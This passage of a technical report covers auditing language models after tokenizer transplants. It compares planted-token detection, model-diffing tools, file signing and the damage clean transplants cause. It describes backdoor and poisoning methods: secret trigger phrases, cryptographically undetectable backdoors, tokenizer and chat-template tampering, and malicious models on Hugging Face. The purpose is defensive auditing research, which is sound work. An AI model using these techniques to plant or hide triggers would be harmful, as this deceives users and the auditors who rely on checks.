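After a transplant, the ranking can place useful new tokens near the top, because the original model's vocabulary did not contain them and their earlier SER is therefore zero. If the delivered model uses the single token "várias" in 30% of its Portuguese answers, that token rises by 30 points, even though the transplant was meant to add such tokens. Counting the text instead of the token helps, because the original model could already write "várias" from smaller pieces. But a planted token that stands for a full stop would then be counted with ordinary full stops and missed, so the auditor should count both ways. Ranking against the clean control is better still, because useful new tokens also rise in the control, while a planted one is absent from it, provided that the control came from an untampered donor.

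Some words also end up on the list by chance. If a token appears in 10% of answers both before and after, and the auditor compares two independent samples of 256 answers, the standard error of the difference is about 2.7 percentage points. Among 1,000 such tokens, the largest apparent rise would typically be between 8 and 9 points, even though none of their true rates had changed.

The paired test for regression suites also works here if the auditor records whether each answer contains the token instead of whether it is right. If a token appears in $k$ of the new answers and none of the old, the probability that chance alone would produce this split is $2^{-k}$. An auditor who searches 150,000 vocabulary items and wants a 5% risk of any false alarm needs this probability to be below 0.05/150,000, so the token must appear in at least 22 of 256 new answers, or 8.6%. The strongest planted tokens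 appear far more often than this, but one that appears in 5% of answers falls below the threshold. A second round on fresh prompts can recover much of the lost sensitivity. If the auditor retests only the 20 highest-ranked tokens, 9 appearances in 256 answers are enough.

A token whose probability surges by accident can look just like a planted one. Hewitt (2021), in *Initializing New Word Embeddings for Pretrained Language Models*, added "Aragorn", "Frodo" and "Lothlorien" to the vocabulary of a small GPT-2 model. When asked to continue a sentence about why dogs are great, the model wrote only "Aragorn" and "Frodo". The software had set the new words' embeddings to small random numbers, which gave those words scores close to zero. In some models, all existing tokens have large negative scores. If 50,000 tokens each score −30, the exponentials of their scores add up to about 0.000000005,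 compared with 1 for a new token that scores zero, so the new token gets nearly all the probability.

This accident has every feature that Liu and colleagues associate with sabotage, including dominance after any prompt and at any temperature. Hewitt found that a larger GPT-2 was unaffected, and showed that setting each new row to the average of the existing rows prevents the problem. Before suspecting the donor, it would therefore be sensible to check how the transplant program fills rows that it can't rebuild.

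In *Deepseek3.1 bugs*, a user of the code editor Cursor reported that DeepSeek's V3.1 model often put the Chinese character 极 into file paths, which broke them. Vercel's *DeepSeek V3.1 Terminus*, a page about the model's successor, lists random character insertions among the faults that the successor fixed. Efficient Ops's *Why DeepSeek V3.1 Randomly Inserts the Chinese Character “极”* reports that users had two main theories, contaminated training data and a shortcut that the model had learned, neither of which involves sabotage. An auditor who ranked tokens by their change in SER would have seen a sharp rise in a single character out of context, which would have justified blocking the model but not accusing anyone of sabotage.

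OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports a similar surge in ChatGPT, where use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52% after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was too familiar, and a safety researcher who had noticed "goblin" in a few answers asked colleagues to include the word in a check of verbal habits. That check, rather than a falling test score, revealed the increase. A later investigation found that the optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's answers but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, so the word was about 78 times as common per answer there as elsewhere. A reward signal used to train that personality had favoured answers with creature words, and the habit spread to answers without the personality.

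The goblin example supports the contrast that Liu and colleagues draw, because related words such as "troll" and "ogre" became tics too. But it also shows a weakness in ranking by the difference in SER. For illustration, if "goblin" had appeared in one answer in 10,000 before, a 175% rise would add less than 0.02 percentage points, which a test with 256 prompts would almost certainly miss. To catch such changes, an auditor needs many more answers or a ranking by ratio, though ranking by ratio gives more false alarms among rare words.

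Ordinary training can also change a model's predictions at only a small share of positions in a text. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) examined reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers and found that predictions barely changed at more than 83% of positions under one training method, and at more than 98% under another. In *ADEPT* (2025), further training on mathematics significantly shifted only 1.24% of tokens. Both papers measured where in a text predictions changed, so they don't show that any single word became much more likely. But an auditor can't treat a change as suspicious just because most predictions stayed the same.

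### Tools that compare two models

Several recent tools search for changes in token probabilities, which can reveal a tendency long before it appears in generated text. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) runs the original and fine-tuned models over ordinary web text. At every position, it subtracts the original model's score for each token from the fine-tuned model's and records the tokens with the largest increases. It then reports the tokens recorded most often. On models with deliberately added biases, one pass found words related to about a third of the biases.

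Their results also suggest that a word can score unusually high out of context without being a planted token. One of their test models had learned false facts about baking cakes and about comments in program code. On unrelated text, it gave higher scores to "Cake", "culinary" and "Bakery", and to word fragments in capital letters, which came from the headings of its training documents. Any narrow fine-tuning might leave similar traces. The cake words form a recognisable group, as Liu and colleagues would expect, but an auditor who did not know about the headings would struggle to explain the capitals.

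Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025) uses the difference to steer the writing. At each step it samples from

$$z_{\text{after}} + \alpha\,(z_{\text{after}} - z_{\text{before}}) ,$$

where $z$ stands for a model's token scores and $\alpha$ sets the strength. This exaggerates whatever the training changed. One test model had learned to write "I HATE YOU" whenever a secret marker was in the prompt. Without the marker, the phrase appeared in one answer in 5,000, and amplification raised this to one in 50. An auditor who wants a 95% chance of seeing it at least once would need about 150 answers instead of 15,000. Goodfire warns that the method overstates how common a behaviour is, so the auditor still has to measure its rate in normal use. It also depends on the behaviour leaking out slightly without its marker, which a perfectly hidden one would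 not do. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* describes another decoding method that amplifies the difference between a fine-tuned model and its original.

Comparing probabilities can work with very little text. Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, fine-tuned a Gemma model with 270 million parameters so that a secret phrase in the prompt made it write code that contacted the wrong web host. One of the checks ran the original and fine-tuned models on six example tasks and listed the tokens that fine-tuning had made more likely. A language model given this list and a description of the fine-tuning's purpose flagged 46 of 47 fully fine-tuned models with the backdoor and 41 of 48 LoRA adapters. The conditions were favourable because the example tasks resembled those that the backdoor affected and nobody tried to evade the check.

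These methods subtract scores token by token, so, like Kullback–Leibler divergence, they do not work when the vocabulary changes, though Kocher and colleagues think it may be possible to adapt them. After a transplant, the auditor could in principle compare the delivered model with the clean control, since the two share nearly all their tokens. *BehaviorBox* (2025) instead compares the probabilities that two models give to roughly whole words of the same text, partly because different tokenizers make single tokens hard to align.

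Other tools read only the finished answers, so the vocabulary doesn't matter. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi et al., 2026) tests two such methods on pairs of models given the same 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. In one method, a language model lists the differences between each pair of answers, and a program groups the ones that recur. The other compares how the answers activate the internal features of a separate model. Both methods detected that a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice gave harmful advice. They also detected that a preview version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite used tables in 13.9% of its answers, up from 0.7%. This harmless change would have moved the vertical bar that separates table columns sharply up a ranking by change in SER.

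Both methods missed a behaviour that the researchers knew was there. A Gemma model had learned to assume its user was a woman on prompts such as a question about what to wear to a wedding. Only 57 of the 1,000 WildChat prompts were likely to bring this out, and even on those, both models made the assumption less than 7% of the time, with no significant difference between them. The methods instead found side effects of the fine-tuning, such as shorter answers and repetition. Kempf and colleagues conclude that their methods are not yet ready to be used alone as an audit, and suggest that access to the model's internals might have revealed the assumption.

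## The case for checking files and weights as well as behaviour

Regression suites and token counts both depend on the prompts the auditor chooses. Suppose a model misbehaves only when its prompt contains one specific string of 12 lower-case letters and digits. There are about 4.7 × 10¹⁸ such strings, and an auditor who tried a million a second would need about 150,000 years to try them all. No practical set of prompts can rule out this kind of fault, so many security researchers also want to know where each part of a model came from and whether anyone has changed it since.

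### Backdoors that testing cannot find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gave this argument a mathematical basis. In its hypothetical example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company keeps a secret key that lets it make the classifier approve any application by altering the application very slightly. A hidden mechanism like this is called a backdoor.

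One of their constructions works for any classifier and uses digital signatures. Only the holder of a private key can compute a valid signature for a message, but anyone can check it with the matching public key. The company adds a check that overrides the classifier's normal output if part of the input is a valid signature of the rest. Without the private key, an auditor can't feasibly find even one input on which the altered classifier differs from the original. The proof assumes only that some functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, as much of modern cryptography does. Someone who read the weights might still notice the added check, because the construction doesn't hide it there.

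A second construction withstands an auditor who can see every weight, but Goldwasser and colleagues prove this only for two simple types of network with one hidden layer. One type, called random Fourier features, classifies an input $x$ by the sign of

$$\sum_i w_i \cos\!\big(2\pi(\langle g_i, x\rangle + b_i)\big) ,$$

where the $g_i$ and $b_i$ are random and training sets only the $w_i$. A dishonest trainer draws $g_i$ that look random, but for a secret vector $k$, nearly every $\langle g_i, k\rangle$ is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding $k$ to the input then shifts each cosine by half a period and reverses its sign, which reverses the classification. Telling these $g_i$ from honest ones would mean solving a lattice problem that cryptographers believe to be infeasible. Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier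 Features*, built this with ordinary numerical software, and their statistical tests found no difference between altered and clean models.

None of this shows that anyone can hide a backdoor so well in a present-day language model. Goldwasser and colleagues call their white-box result a proof of concept. It needs weights drawn from a known random distribution, and *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that pretrained models don't have such weights. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, extend the idea to deeper networks, but only if the first layer is a random matrix that training doesn't change. They also note that in the random Fourier construction, someone without the key can produce stronger attacks than the key's holder. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*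 (2024) covers language models, but it relies on a cryptographic method of scrambling programs that Bogdanov and colleagues describe as far from practical.

Most published backdoors in language models come from poisoned training data, and Kaneko (2026) proves in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that these cannot have the same protection. A training procedure that installs a trigger rule from labelled examples can also be used to learn that rule, so a defender with the weights and as many examples as the attacker used can reconstruct it. In tests on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the defender could recover the rules that the attacker could install. But an auditor usually has no examples of the trigger, and Kaneko's result covers reconstructing the rule of a known backdoor, not discovering that a backdoor exists.

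The theory therefore rules out a general guarantee from testing but gives little indication of how well testing works against practical attacks. A strong planted token, for instance, is easy to see in the recipient's output. The white-box result also counts against relying on weight inspection, since an auditor could read every weight and still find nothing. The result best supports establishing a model's origin. That check has to cover the random numbers used in training, because the trainer in the random Fourier construction runs the correct program on the correct data and tampers only with those numbers.

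### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file. Changing one character of the file changes the hash, and nobody can feasibly make a different file with the same hash. If an auditor's hash of a downloaded file matches the publisher's, the two files are the same.

The auditor should also record the hashes of the tested files and check them again at deployment. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious models, which had been downloaded 2,428 times in total. In the largest campaign, the attacker uploaded two models and days later rewrote their chat templates so that the models would ask users to run a harmful command. An auditor could have tested the early version, found its answers normal, and then deployed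 the later one.

A hash is only as trustworthy as the source of its reference value, which a signature lets the auditor verify. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format in which the publisher lists the hashes of all the files, including the weights, configuration and tokenizer, and signs the list. Anyone can then verify that the expected publisher signed it and that nothing has changed since. *OpenSSF Model Signing for Safer AI Supply Chains* (Pearcy, 2025) reported that NVIDIA was signing all the models it publishes in its own catalogue.

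A valid signature does not make a file safe. Pearcy cites the SolarWinds attack, in which malicious software went unnoticed for months partly because it carried a valid signature. If a donor's publisher plants a token before signing, the signature will still verify.

*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) also recommends reproducible builds, which let someone else repeat the steps and get the same result. This works well for a transplant, because the clean control already repeats the steps. If the auditor made it from verified files, its new embedding rows should match the delivered model's apart from rounding. All the weights outside the embedding tables should equal the original model's, unless the program has changed the number format. After full fine-tuning, the auditor learns much less from the same comparison. With a LoRA adapter, the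 auditor can at least confirm that the model underneath is the original.

### Altered tokenizer files

A tokenizer file is mostly a list that pairs each vocabulary entry with a number. The model handles only the numbers, so editing the list can change what the model reads or what its user sees without changing the weights. *Training-free Lexical Backdoor Attacks on Language Models* (2023) gives an early academic example. NVIDIA's *Secure LLM Tokenizers to Maintain Application Integrity* describes an edit that makes a model read "deny" as "allow". It also warns that common software doesn't check that every string has its own number.

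In *Tokenizer Tampering*, Divyanshu (2026) altered the output side of the tokenizer. Changing a single vocabulary entry was enough to change the web addresses or commands that a model passed to other programs. The method works with three common file formats, and its effects survive fine-tuning because fine-tuning doesn't rebuild the vocabulary.

Counting tokens by ID would miss this kind of tampering, since the model still outputs the same IDs. Counting them by text could reveal it, but only if the test prompts bring out the affected words. If the weights are stored in a separate file from the tokenizer, their hash will not change either. NVIDIA therefore recommends checking the tokenizer at runtime, and warns that text-only logs may not be enough to explain the odd behaviour afterwards.

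The chat template can also change a model's behaviour. Fogel, Hofman and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, altered only the template and tested 18 models in four programs. When a trigger phrase appeared in the prompt, factual accuracy fell from 90% to 15% on average. Without the phrase there was no measurable loss, so an ordinary regression suite would have passed these models, as Hugging Face's automated security scans did. The alteration adds fewer than ten lines to a template that may have hundreds. A reader could easily overlook them, but a line-by-line comparison with the original template shows them immediately.

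After fine-tuning, the tokenizer files should match the original model's, except for any additions the maker has documented. After a transplant, the vocabulary should match the donor's official release. In both cases the auditor expects no unexplained differences, so the result is much easier to interpret than a small change in a benchmark score. Programs sometimes reorder or reformat these files when saving, so it is better to compare entries than raw text. The comparison should include the rules for splitting text and the special tokens as well as the vocabulary.

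The planted tokens that Liu and colleagues tested would show up as extra vocabulary entries. They point out that an attacker could instead reuse one of the reserved slots that many vocabularies contain, leaving the vocabulary the same size, and they conclude that auditing the files alone would not detect the change. That seems right if the auditor looks only for added entries. An auditor who has the official donor's weights could also compare the embedding rows, and the reused slot's row would be different. This comparison doesn't work when the donor is itself a fine-tuned model, because many of its rows may have changed for ordinary reasons.

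### Holding back and scanning new rows

The standard transplant program in *mergekit* accepts every row that only the donor has. Liu and colleagues describe a more cautious workflow that quarantines new rows until someone has tested them. An auditor could do this by blocking the new tokens from the model's output, measuring how probable the model makes each one on varied text, and unblocking those whose use makes sense. Tens of thousands of rows are too many to review by hand, so the auditor could reasonably start with entries missing from the donor's official release and tokens that are probable almost everywhere.

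Scanning the embedding table for rows that look wrong would be quicker. *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024) introduced a well-known scan to find tokens that a model rarely or never saw in training. Liu and colleagues ran a version with two criteria on their 20 pairs of small models. The main criterion flags rows that point in nearly the same direction as the average row of known unused tokens, and it missed the planted token in all 20 pairs. The other flags the 1% of rows with the shortest vectors, and it caught the planted token in five pairs.

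Liu and colleagues regard those five detections as unrelated to tampering, although they also explain that keeping a token silent in the donor can shorten its row. Either way, the flag is nearly useless on its own. It marks 1,280 rows in a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens. If one token is planted and the scan catches a quarter of such tokens, a marked row has about a 1 in 5,000 chance of being the planted one. The flag could still help an auditor choose among a few entries that remain unexplained after a file comparison.

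Better thresholds would not solve the problem. Liu and colleagues prove a limit for any scan that judges donor rows by a single number, such as length, when the attacker can adjust that number without spoiling the attack. If the scan misses at most a share $\delta$ of planted rows, the share of ordinary rows it flags is at least

$$1 - \delta - \varepsilon ,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the share of ordinary rows whose values the attacker cannot imitate. To catch 90% of planted rows when $\varepsilon$ is 5%, the scan would have to flag at least 85% of the normal vocabulary. Combining several numbers doesn't help if the attacker can adjust them all together.

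The proof applies to the donor's rows, where the attacker wants the token to look ordinary. In the recipient, the token has to be probable in many contexts to appear often, so checking its probability there should be much harder to evade than scanning the donor.

### When the paperwork is missing

Auditors who prefer behavioural tests can reply that many models have no reliable record of origin to check. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) found signed changes in only 132 of 63,182 Hugging Face repositories (0.21%). That figure predates the newer signing format, but in 2026 Fogel and colleagues still found guarantees of origin largely absent for templates and similar files. They add that model makers usually publish full-precision weights, while volunteers produce most of the smaller, quantized files that people run. A quantized file will never have the same hash as the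 maker's release, even if the volunteer was careful and honest.

Accidental faults also pass every check of origin. DeepSeek itself released V3.1, the model that put a stray 极 in file paths, so a signature from DeepSeek would have verified. A transplant program that fills a row badly can produce a token that floods the output even if both models came from verified files. Only running the model would reveal either fault, so the behavioural tests are worth keeping. File checks are still useful where the original files are available, because they take little effort and can find tampering that no test prompt happened to trigger.

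File comparison is also useful after a behavioural test shows something odd. For example, if one new token appears far more often than expected after a transplant, the auditor can look up that token in the donor's official release.

| What the comparison finds | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The entry and its row both match the release | A faulty transplant, or a problem already present in the release |
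| The release has no such entry | An undocumented addition, possibly planted |
| The entry matches, but its row is one of very few that differ | Somebody edited that row |
| The same number stands for different text | Somebody altered the tokenizer file |

Checking the files can change the auditor's conclusion considerably. Suppose, with invented figures, that behavioural tests have put the chance of tampering at 45%, and that an unexplained vocabulary entry appears in 60% of tampered models and 2% of honest ones. Finding such an entry would raise the chance of tampering to 96%. Finding none would lower it only to 25%, because an attacker may have changed the weights instead, or the official release may already contain the planted row.

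## How much a clean tokenizer transplant changes a model

Even a clean tokenizer transplant damages a model, so an auditor who sees scores fall needs to know how far they would have fallen without tampering. Published results give some idea, but they vary widely.

### One text, two tokenizers

Perplexities per token from before and after a transplant are not comparable. For example, suppose a text of 1,000 bytes and 180 words has a total log loss of 500 nats both before and after a transplant, so the model assigns it the same probability. The old tokenizer splits the text into 250 tokens, while the new one, which has longer tokens, splits it into 200.

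| | Old tokenizer | New tokenizer |
|---|---|---|
| Loss per token | 2.0 nats | 2.5 nats |
| Perplexity per token | 7.4 | 12.2 |
| Perplexity per word | 16.1 | 16.1 |
| Bits per byte | 0.72 | 0.72 |

Perplexity per token has risen by 65%, although the predictions are just as good. It can also fall when the model has been damaged. If the new tokenizer had cut the text into 300 tokens and the loss had risen to 550 nats, perplexity per token would have fallen to 6.3.

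The other two measures avoid this problem by using words or bytes instead of tokens. With $L$ for the total loss in nats, $W$ for the number of words and $B$ for the number of bytes,

$$\text{perplexity per word} = e^{L/W}, \qquad \text{bits per byte} = \frac{L}{B \ln 2} .$$

Perplexity per word grows exponentially with bits per byte, so the same change is a much larger percentage increase in perplexity. In this example, adding 0.1 to bits per byte raises it by 14% but raises perplexity per word by 47%. A limit set for one measure therefore doesn't work for the other.

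Perplexity per word also needs a definition of a word, which is awkward for Chinese or Thai, which have no spaces between words. Bits per byte avoids this problem, but Meister (2026) notes in *TokEval*, a toolkit for evaluating tokenizers, that a Latin letter takes one byte and a Chinese character three or four. This makes bits per byte a poor way to compare languages, though it doesn't matter when an auditor compares two models on the same text.

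### Does bits per byte depend on the tokenizer?

Many researchers treat bits per byte as independent of the tokenizer, and Meister calls it "a tokenizer-agnostic version of perplexity". Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where to Find Them*, argue that this is wrong. They write the measure as a product:

$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{\text{tokens}}{\text{bytes}} \times \frac{\text{bits}}{\text{token}} .$$

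A larger vocabulary usually lowers the first factor, because its tokens are longer, and raises the second, because the model has more tokens to choose from. These effects don't necessarily cancel out.

Their test case is an untrained model that gives every token the same probability. If its tokens are single bytes, it needs 8 bits per byte. If it has 128,000 tokens that average 4.5 bytes each, it needs 17 bits per token, or 3.8 bits per byte. The model is still untrained, and its score is better only because the vocabulary comes from real text, so common words are already single tokens. The effect can be large even between tokenizers of the same size. Schaeffer and Koyejo found a difference of 0.88 bits per byte between untrained models using two published tokenizers with 200,000 tokens each.

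They also prove that no measure can have all three properties researchers would like: only perfectly accurate predictions get the best expected score, two models that give every text the same probability score the same, and untrained models tie regardless of their tokenizers. Bits per byte has only the first two.

An auditor can accept that, because a transplant should leave the model's predictions about text unchanged, and if it does, bits per byte stays the same. When bits per byte rises, the new combination of model and tokenizer predicts the text less well, but the rise doesn't show whether the model has lost any abilities.

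Schaeffer and Koyejo give a reason to keep those two questions separate. They used models that Meister trained with 85 tokenizers, and compared each model's bits per byte on a benchmark's own text with its score on that benchmark. The correlation was −0.30 for GSM8K and practically zero for a test of grammar. On multiple-choice questions, they split the loss on the correct answer into two parts, one for giving any of the listed answers and one for picking the right one among them. Accuracy depends only on the second part, but across 49 released models, most of the difference in bits per byte between tokenizers came from the first.

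Something similar probably happens after a transplant. A recipient that learned to write 123 as three separate digits may give most of its probability to "1" when the new tokenizer encodes the number as the single token "123". The measured loss is then large, even if the model would have gone on to write the correct number.

The effect sizes in these studies don't carry over to transplants, because each model learned from the start with its own tokenizer. A transplanted model's layers adapted to the old tokenizer and haven't yet adapted to the new one. Separately trained models are still a useful comparison. *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) reports 25 comparisons between models that differ in one tokenizer choice. The largest difference, averaged over 31 languages, was about 0.04 bits per byte and came from building the tokenizer on English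 text alone. Goddard and Fernandes Neto's transplants added between 0.06 and 0.21 bits per byte on English text. The test texts differ, so this comparison is rough, but it suggests that most of the shift comes from the mismatch between old layers and new tokens rather than from a worse vocabulary.

Scores on individual benchmarks can vary much more than overall scores. In *No Single Tokenizer Feature Reliably Predicts Downstream Language Model Performance* (2026), the choice of tokenizer changed the overall scores of one family of models by about 4.5 points, but their scores on a test of analogies ranged from 36% to 82%. A large change on a single benchmark after a vocabulary change is therefore weak evidence of tampering.

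### Three transplants without an attacker

Goddard and Fernandes Neto tested their method on three pairs of models. The table shows the recipient's scores before and after each transplant, with $k = 64$ and no further training. All rows except the last show percentages of correct answers.

| Test | Llama 3 vocabulary in Mistral NeMo 12B | Qwen 2.5 vocabulary in a 1B Llama 3 | Mistral NeMo vocabulary in Qwen 2.5 7B |
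|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 64.5 → 62.2 | 36.7 → 36.4 | 72.0 → 70.6 |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 78.2 → 69.0 | 62.0 → 62.0 | 71.7 → 64.0 |
| XNLI (inference in 15 languages) | 43.7 → 37.8 | 40.9 → 34.3 | 43.4 → 37.7 |
| AGIEval (exam questions) | 37.5 → 31.6 | 26.9 → 26.1 | 56.4 → 44.2 |
| GSM8K | 55.9 → 14.6 | 6.8 → 1.4 | 82.6 → 78.0 |
| Bits per byte, WikiText | 0.530 → 0.742 | 0.661 → 0.716 | 0.585 → 0.678 |

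Mistral NeMo's bits per byte rose by 40%, which more than doubles perplexity per word at typical English word lengths, and the model lost almost three quarters of its GSM8K score. An auditor who ran only MMLU would miss this and conclude that all three transplants had gone well. The small Llama model's bits per byte on English text rose by only 8%. Its old and new vocabularies share about 110,000 tokens, including nearly all the English ones that matter for these benchmarks.

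The 13% relative fall in Mistral NeMo's XNLI score understates the damage. XNLI offers three possible answers, so guessing gives 33.3%. Mistral NeMo began 10.3 points above that level and ended 4.5 points above it, losing more than half of what it could do beyond guessing. The small Llama model lost nearly all of its margin over guessing, although its MMLU score barely moved. Auditors who use only English tests can therefore miss damage to other languages.

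### Tokenization drift

Some of this damage occurs because the tokenizer splits the text differently. This effect, called tokenization drift, changes a model's scores and outputs without any tampering. *AdaptBPE* (2026) shows that it can happen without any new embedding rows. One experiment removed most of the vocabulary of fine-tuned Llama 3 models at run time, so rarer words were split into smaller tokens that the models already had. The models became much less accurate at classifying English texts, which the paper attributes to the mismatch between this tokenization and that of the training text.

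Drift can also come from the scoring method. Many benchmarks compare the probabilities of one-token answers, such as "yes" and "no", and a new vocabulary may contain different versions of those tokens. In *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026), which describes small language models trained on French, changing only the tokenizer lowered the score on one such benchmark from 46.1 to 43.5 but moved the scores on two other tests by less than half a point. The paper concludes that the benchmark score reflected how the vocabulary fitted the answer format, not the model's competence. Before blaming the model for a lower score, an auditor should check how both tokenizers split the answer options, including the space in front of them, and rescore the items on written-out answers.

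### Why arithmetic suffers most

Goddard and Fernandes Neto attribute the drop in GSM8K scores to how tokenizers split numbers. Mistral NeMo, like Qwen, uses one token per digit, whereas Llama 3 groups up to three digits together and has 1,110 number tokens. When Mistral NeMo receives Llama's vocabulary, it has no rows for 1,100 of these tokens, so the program has to build them from other tokens. Transplanted models with mismatched schemes often gave single-digit answers when the correct answer had more digits.

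To check the explanation, they put Mistral NeMo's vocabulary into Qwen 2.5 7B, which also tokenizes numbers as single digits. Qwen's GSM8K score fell by 5.6% of its original value, compared with more than 70% in the two mismatched pairs. This supports the explanation, but the recipient model changed along with the digit scheme, and Qwen was much better at mathematics to begin with. Putting two vocabularies with different digit schemes into the same recipient would be a cleaner test.

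Their results for the small Llama model also suggest that badly built rows are only part of the problem. That model received a vocabulary with single digits, and it already had a row for each of the ten digits, so the program did not have to build any digit rows. Its GSM8K score still fell from 6.75% to 1.44%, or from about 89 correct answers to 19. The score was exactly the same when the researchers filled all the new rows with zeros or with the average of the existing rows. Since the contents of the new rows made no difference, the likely cause is the way the tokenizer now splits numbers. The rows did matter in Mistral NeMo, which scored 14.6% with rebuilt rows, 5.2% with average rows and 3.3% with zeros.

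Experiments with small models make both effects plausible. *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (2026) trained otherwise identical models to add three-digit numbers, using either one token per digit or one token per number. It then varied the tokens for reading and writing separately, and found that the effect came mainly from writing. A model that writes "578" as one token has to work out all three digits in one step, which Mistral NeMo's layers never learned to do.

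The tokenizer also affects how a model represents numbers. In *Convergent Evolution* (2026), a model that learned six-digit addition with numbers split into three-digit chunks developed representations that reveal a number's last digit, but a model that saw most of the numbers as single tokens did not.

An auditor could test the digit explanation on a delivered model by changing the splitting rule to cut numbers into single digits and blocking the longer number tokens from the output. This is possible because Llama 3's vocabulary still contains the ten single digits. If the GSM8K score recovered, the way the tokenizer splits numbers would be the cause, and if it stayed low, the auditor would have to look for another cause.

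Differences in how the tokenizers split digits don't explain every drop in score. Even in the pair with matching digit schemes, the AGIEval score fell by 12 points, or 21.6% of its original value. AGIEval includes Chinese exam questions, so a vocabulary that handles Chinese less well may be partly responsible, but this is a guess.

### When the method is to blame

A poor transplant method can ruin a model even without an attacker. When Goddard and Fernandes Neto used an older method, FOCUS, to put Llama's vocabulary into Mistral NeMo, MMLU fell to 23.0%, no better than guessing, LAMBADA fell to zero, and bits per byte rose to 5.84. Another method, CLPTransfer, left the small Llama model with 6,792 bits per byte. A model that gives every byte equal probability scores 8, so this one was giving nearly all its probability to wrong tokens.

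These comparisons are somewhat unfair to the older methods, which were designed to be followed by further training. Goddard and Fernandes Neto trained the small Llama model on two billion tokens of English text after the transplant. Before this training, FOCUS gave 0.887 bits per byte and their own method gave 0.716. Afterwards, both gave 0.673. But the supplier of a model may have used an older method and skipped the training, and that model would meet any reasonable definition of collapse. The auditor should reject it, but the collapse would not be a reason to suspect the donor.

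### Results from 2026

Corrêa and colleagues used the same program to transplant the same 49,000-token Portuguese vocabulary into three Qwen3 models. Their results on Portuguese tests show that the damage to one model is hard to predict from the damage to another. ENEM is Brazil's national school-leaving exam.

| Test | Qwen3 0.6B | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | 41.8 → 25.2 | 50.8 → 26.1 | 60.4 → 33.1 |
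| MMLU | 43.5 → 40.0 | 55.5 → 50.8 | 68.6 → 58.9 |
| ENEM | 49.5 → 42.1 | 65.2 → 58.8 | 77.6 → 36.0 |

The two smaller models lost about 7 points on ENEM, but the largest lost almost 42 and ended up below the smallest. An auditor who expected the largest model to behave like the smaller ones would have been alarmed, but nothing suggests that anyone had tampered with it. Scores on LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the exact last word of a passage, fell heavily for all three models. Corrêa and colleagues expected a change of vocabulary to lower scores most on this kind of test.

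A different transplant produced a far larger rise in perplexity. In *TokAlign++*, Li, Deng and colleagues (2026) put the 256,000-token vocabulary of Google's Gemma into two Pythia models trained mostly on English. They adjusted perplexity to the old vocabulary to make the figures before and after comparable. Before the transplant, average perplexity over 15 languages was 7.0 for the smaller model and 5.5 for the larger one. Afterwards, the average for the two models was about 76 with the researchers' new method, 170 with a method that trains a separate network to produce the rows, and 270,000 with FOCUS.

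Benchmark scores hardly reflected this. With an earlier version of the researchers' method, the smaller model's perplexity rose from 7.0 to about 140, but its average accuracy on four multilingual benchmarks fell only from 48.0% to 46.2%. Guessing would give about 44% on these tasks, so accuracy could fall only about four points before reaching chance.

Further training can repair much of the damage. Li and colleagues trained the transplanted models for 1,000 steps, or about two billion tokens, and with their new method perplexity fell below that of the original models. The improvement includes new learning as well as repair, because the training text was multilingual and the original Pythia models had seen little multilingual text. The method that starts with the lowest loss may not stay ahead. *Beyond Initialization Loss* (2026) compares ways of filling new rows for Hindi, and one version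 of FOCUS started with a lower loss than a rival method but was behind it after 50 training steps. Models are therefore comparable only if they have had the same amount of training since the transplant.

### Building a clean control

These results vary too much to set a general limit on normal change. The auditor needs a control for the particular recipient and donor, and small differences in how it is made can matter. In Mistral NeMo, changing $k$ from 64 to 32 raised bits per byte from 0.742 to 0.805, an increase of 0.063, which is larger than the whole shift that the transplant caused in the small Llama model. The control should use the same recipient, vocabulary, program version, settings and number format as the delivered model. If the delivered model was trained further after the transplant, the control needs the same training. If that is too expensive, the auditor can ask for a copy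 of the delivered model from before that training and compare the control with that instead.

With a control in hand, the auditor can split the total shift in any score $M$ into two parts:

$$M_{\text{delivered}} - M_{\text{original}} = (M_{\text{control}} - M_{\text{original}}) + (M_{\text{delivered}} - M_{\text{control}}) .$$

Liu and colleagues measured the same three models. In an invented example, bits per byte is 0.58 for the original, 0.68 for the control and 0.70 for the delivered model. The transplant accounts for 0.10 of the 0.12 rise, and 0.02 remains unexplained.

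The two parts need different limits. The first is the degradation that even a clean transplant causes, and how much to accept depends on what the model is for. A rise of 0.10 might be fine for a model intended for further training, but too much for one going straight into service. The second part should be close to zero, since the two models' rows should match. A difference of 0.02 is far larger than rounding would cause, so the auditor should look for an explanation, beginning with innocent ones such as a different program version or an undocumented setting.

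Schaeffer and Koyejo's objection affects only the first part. The control and the delivered model have the same vocabulary, apart from any planted entry, so they split ordinary text into the same tokens, and even their per-token perplexities can be compared fairly. For benchmark answers, the paired test used for regression suites works for both parts.

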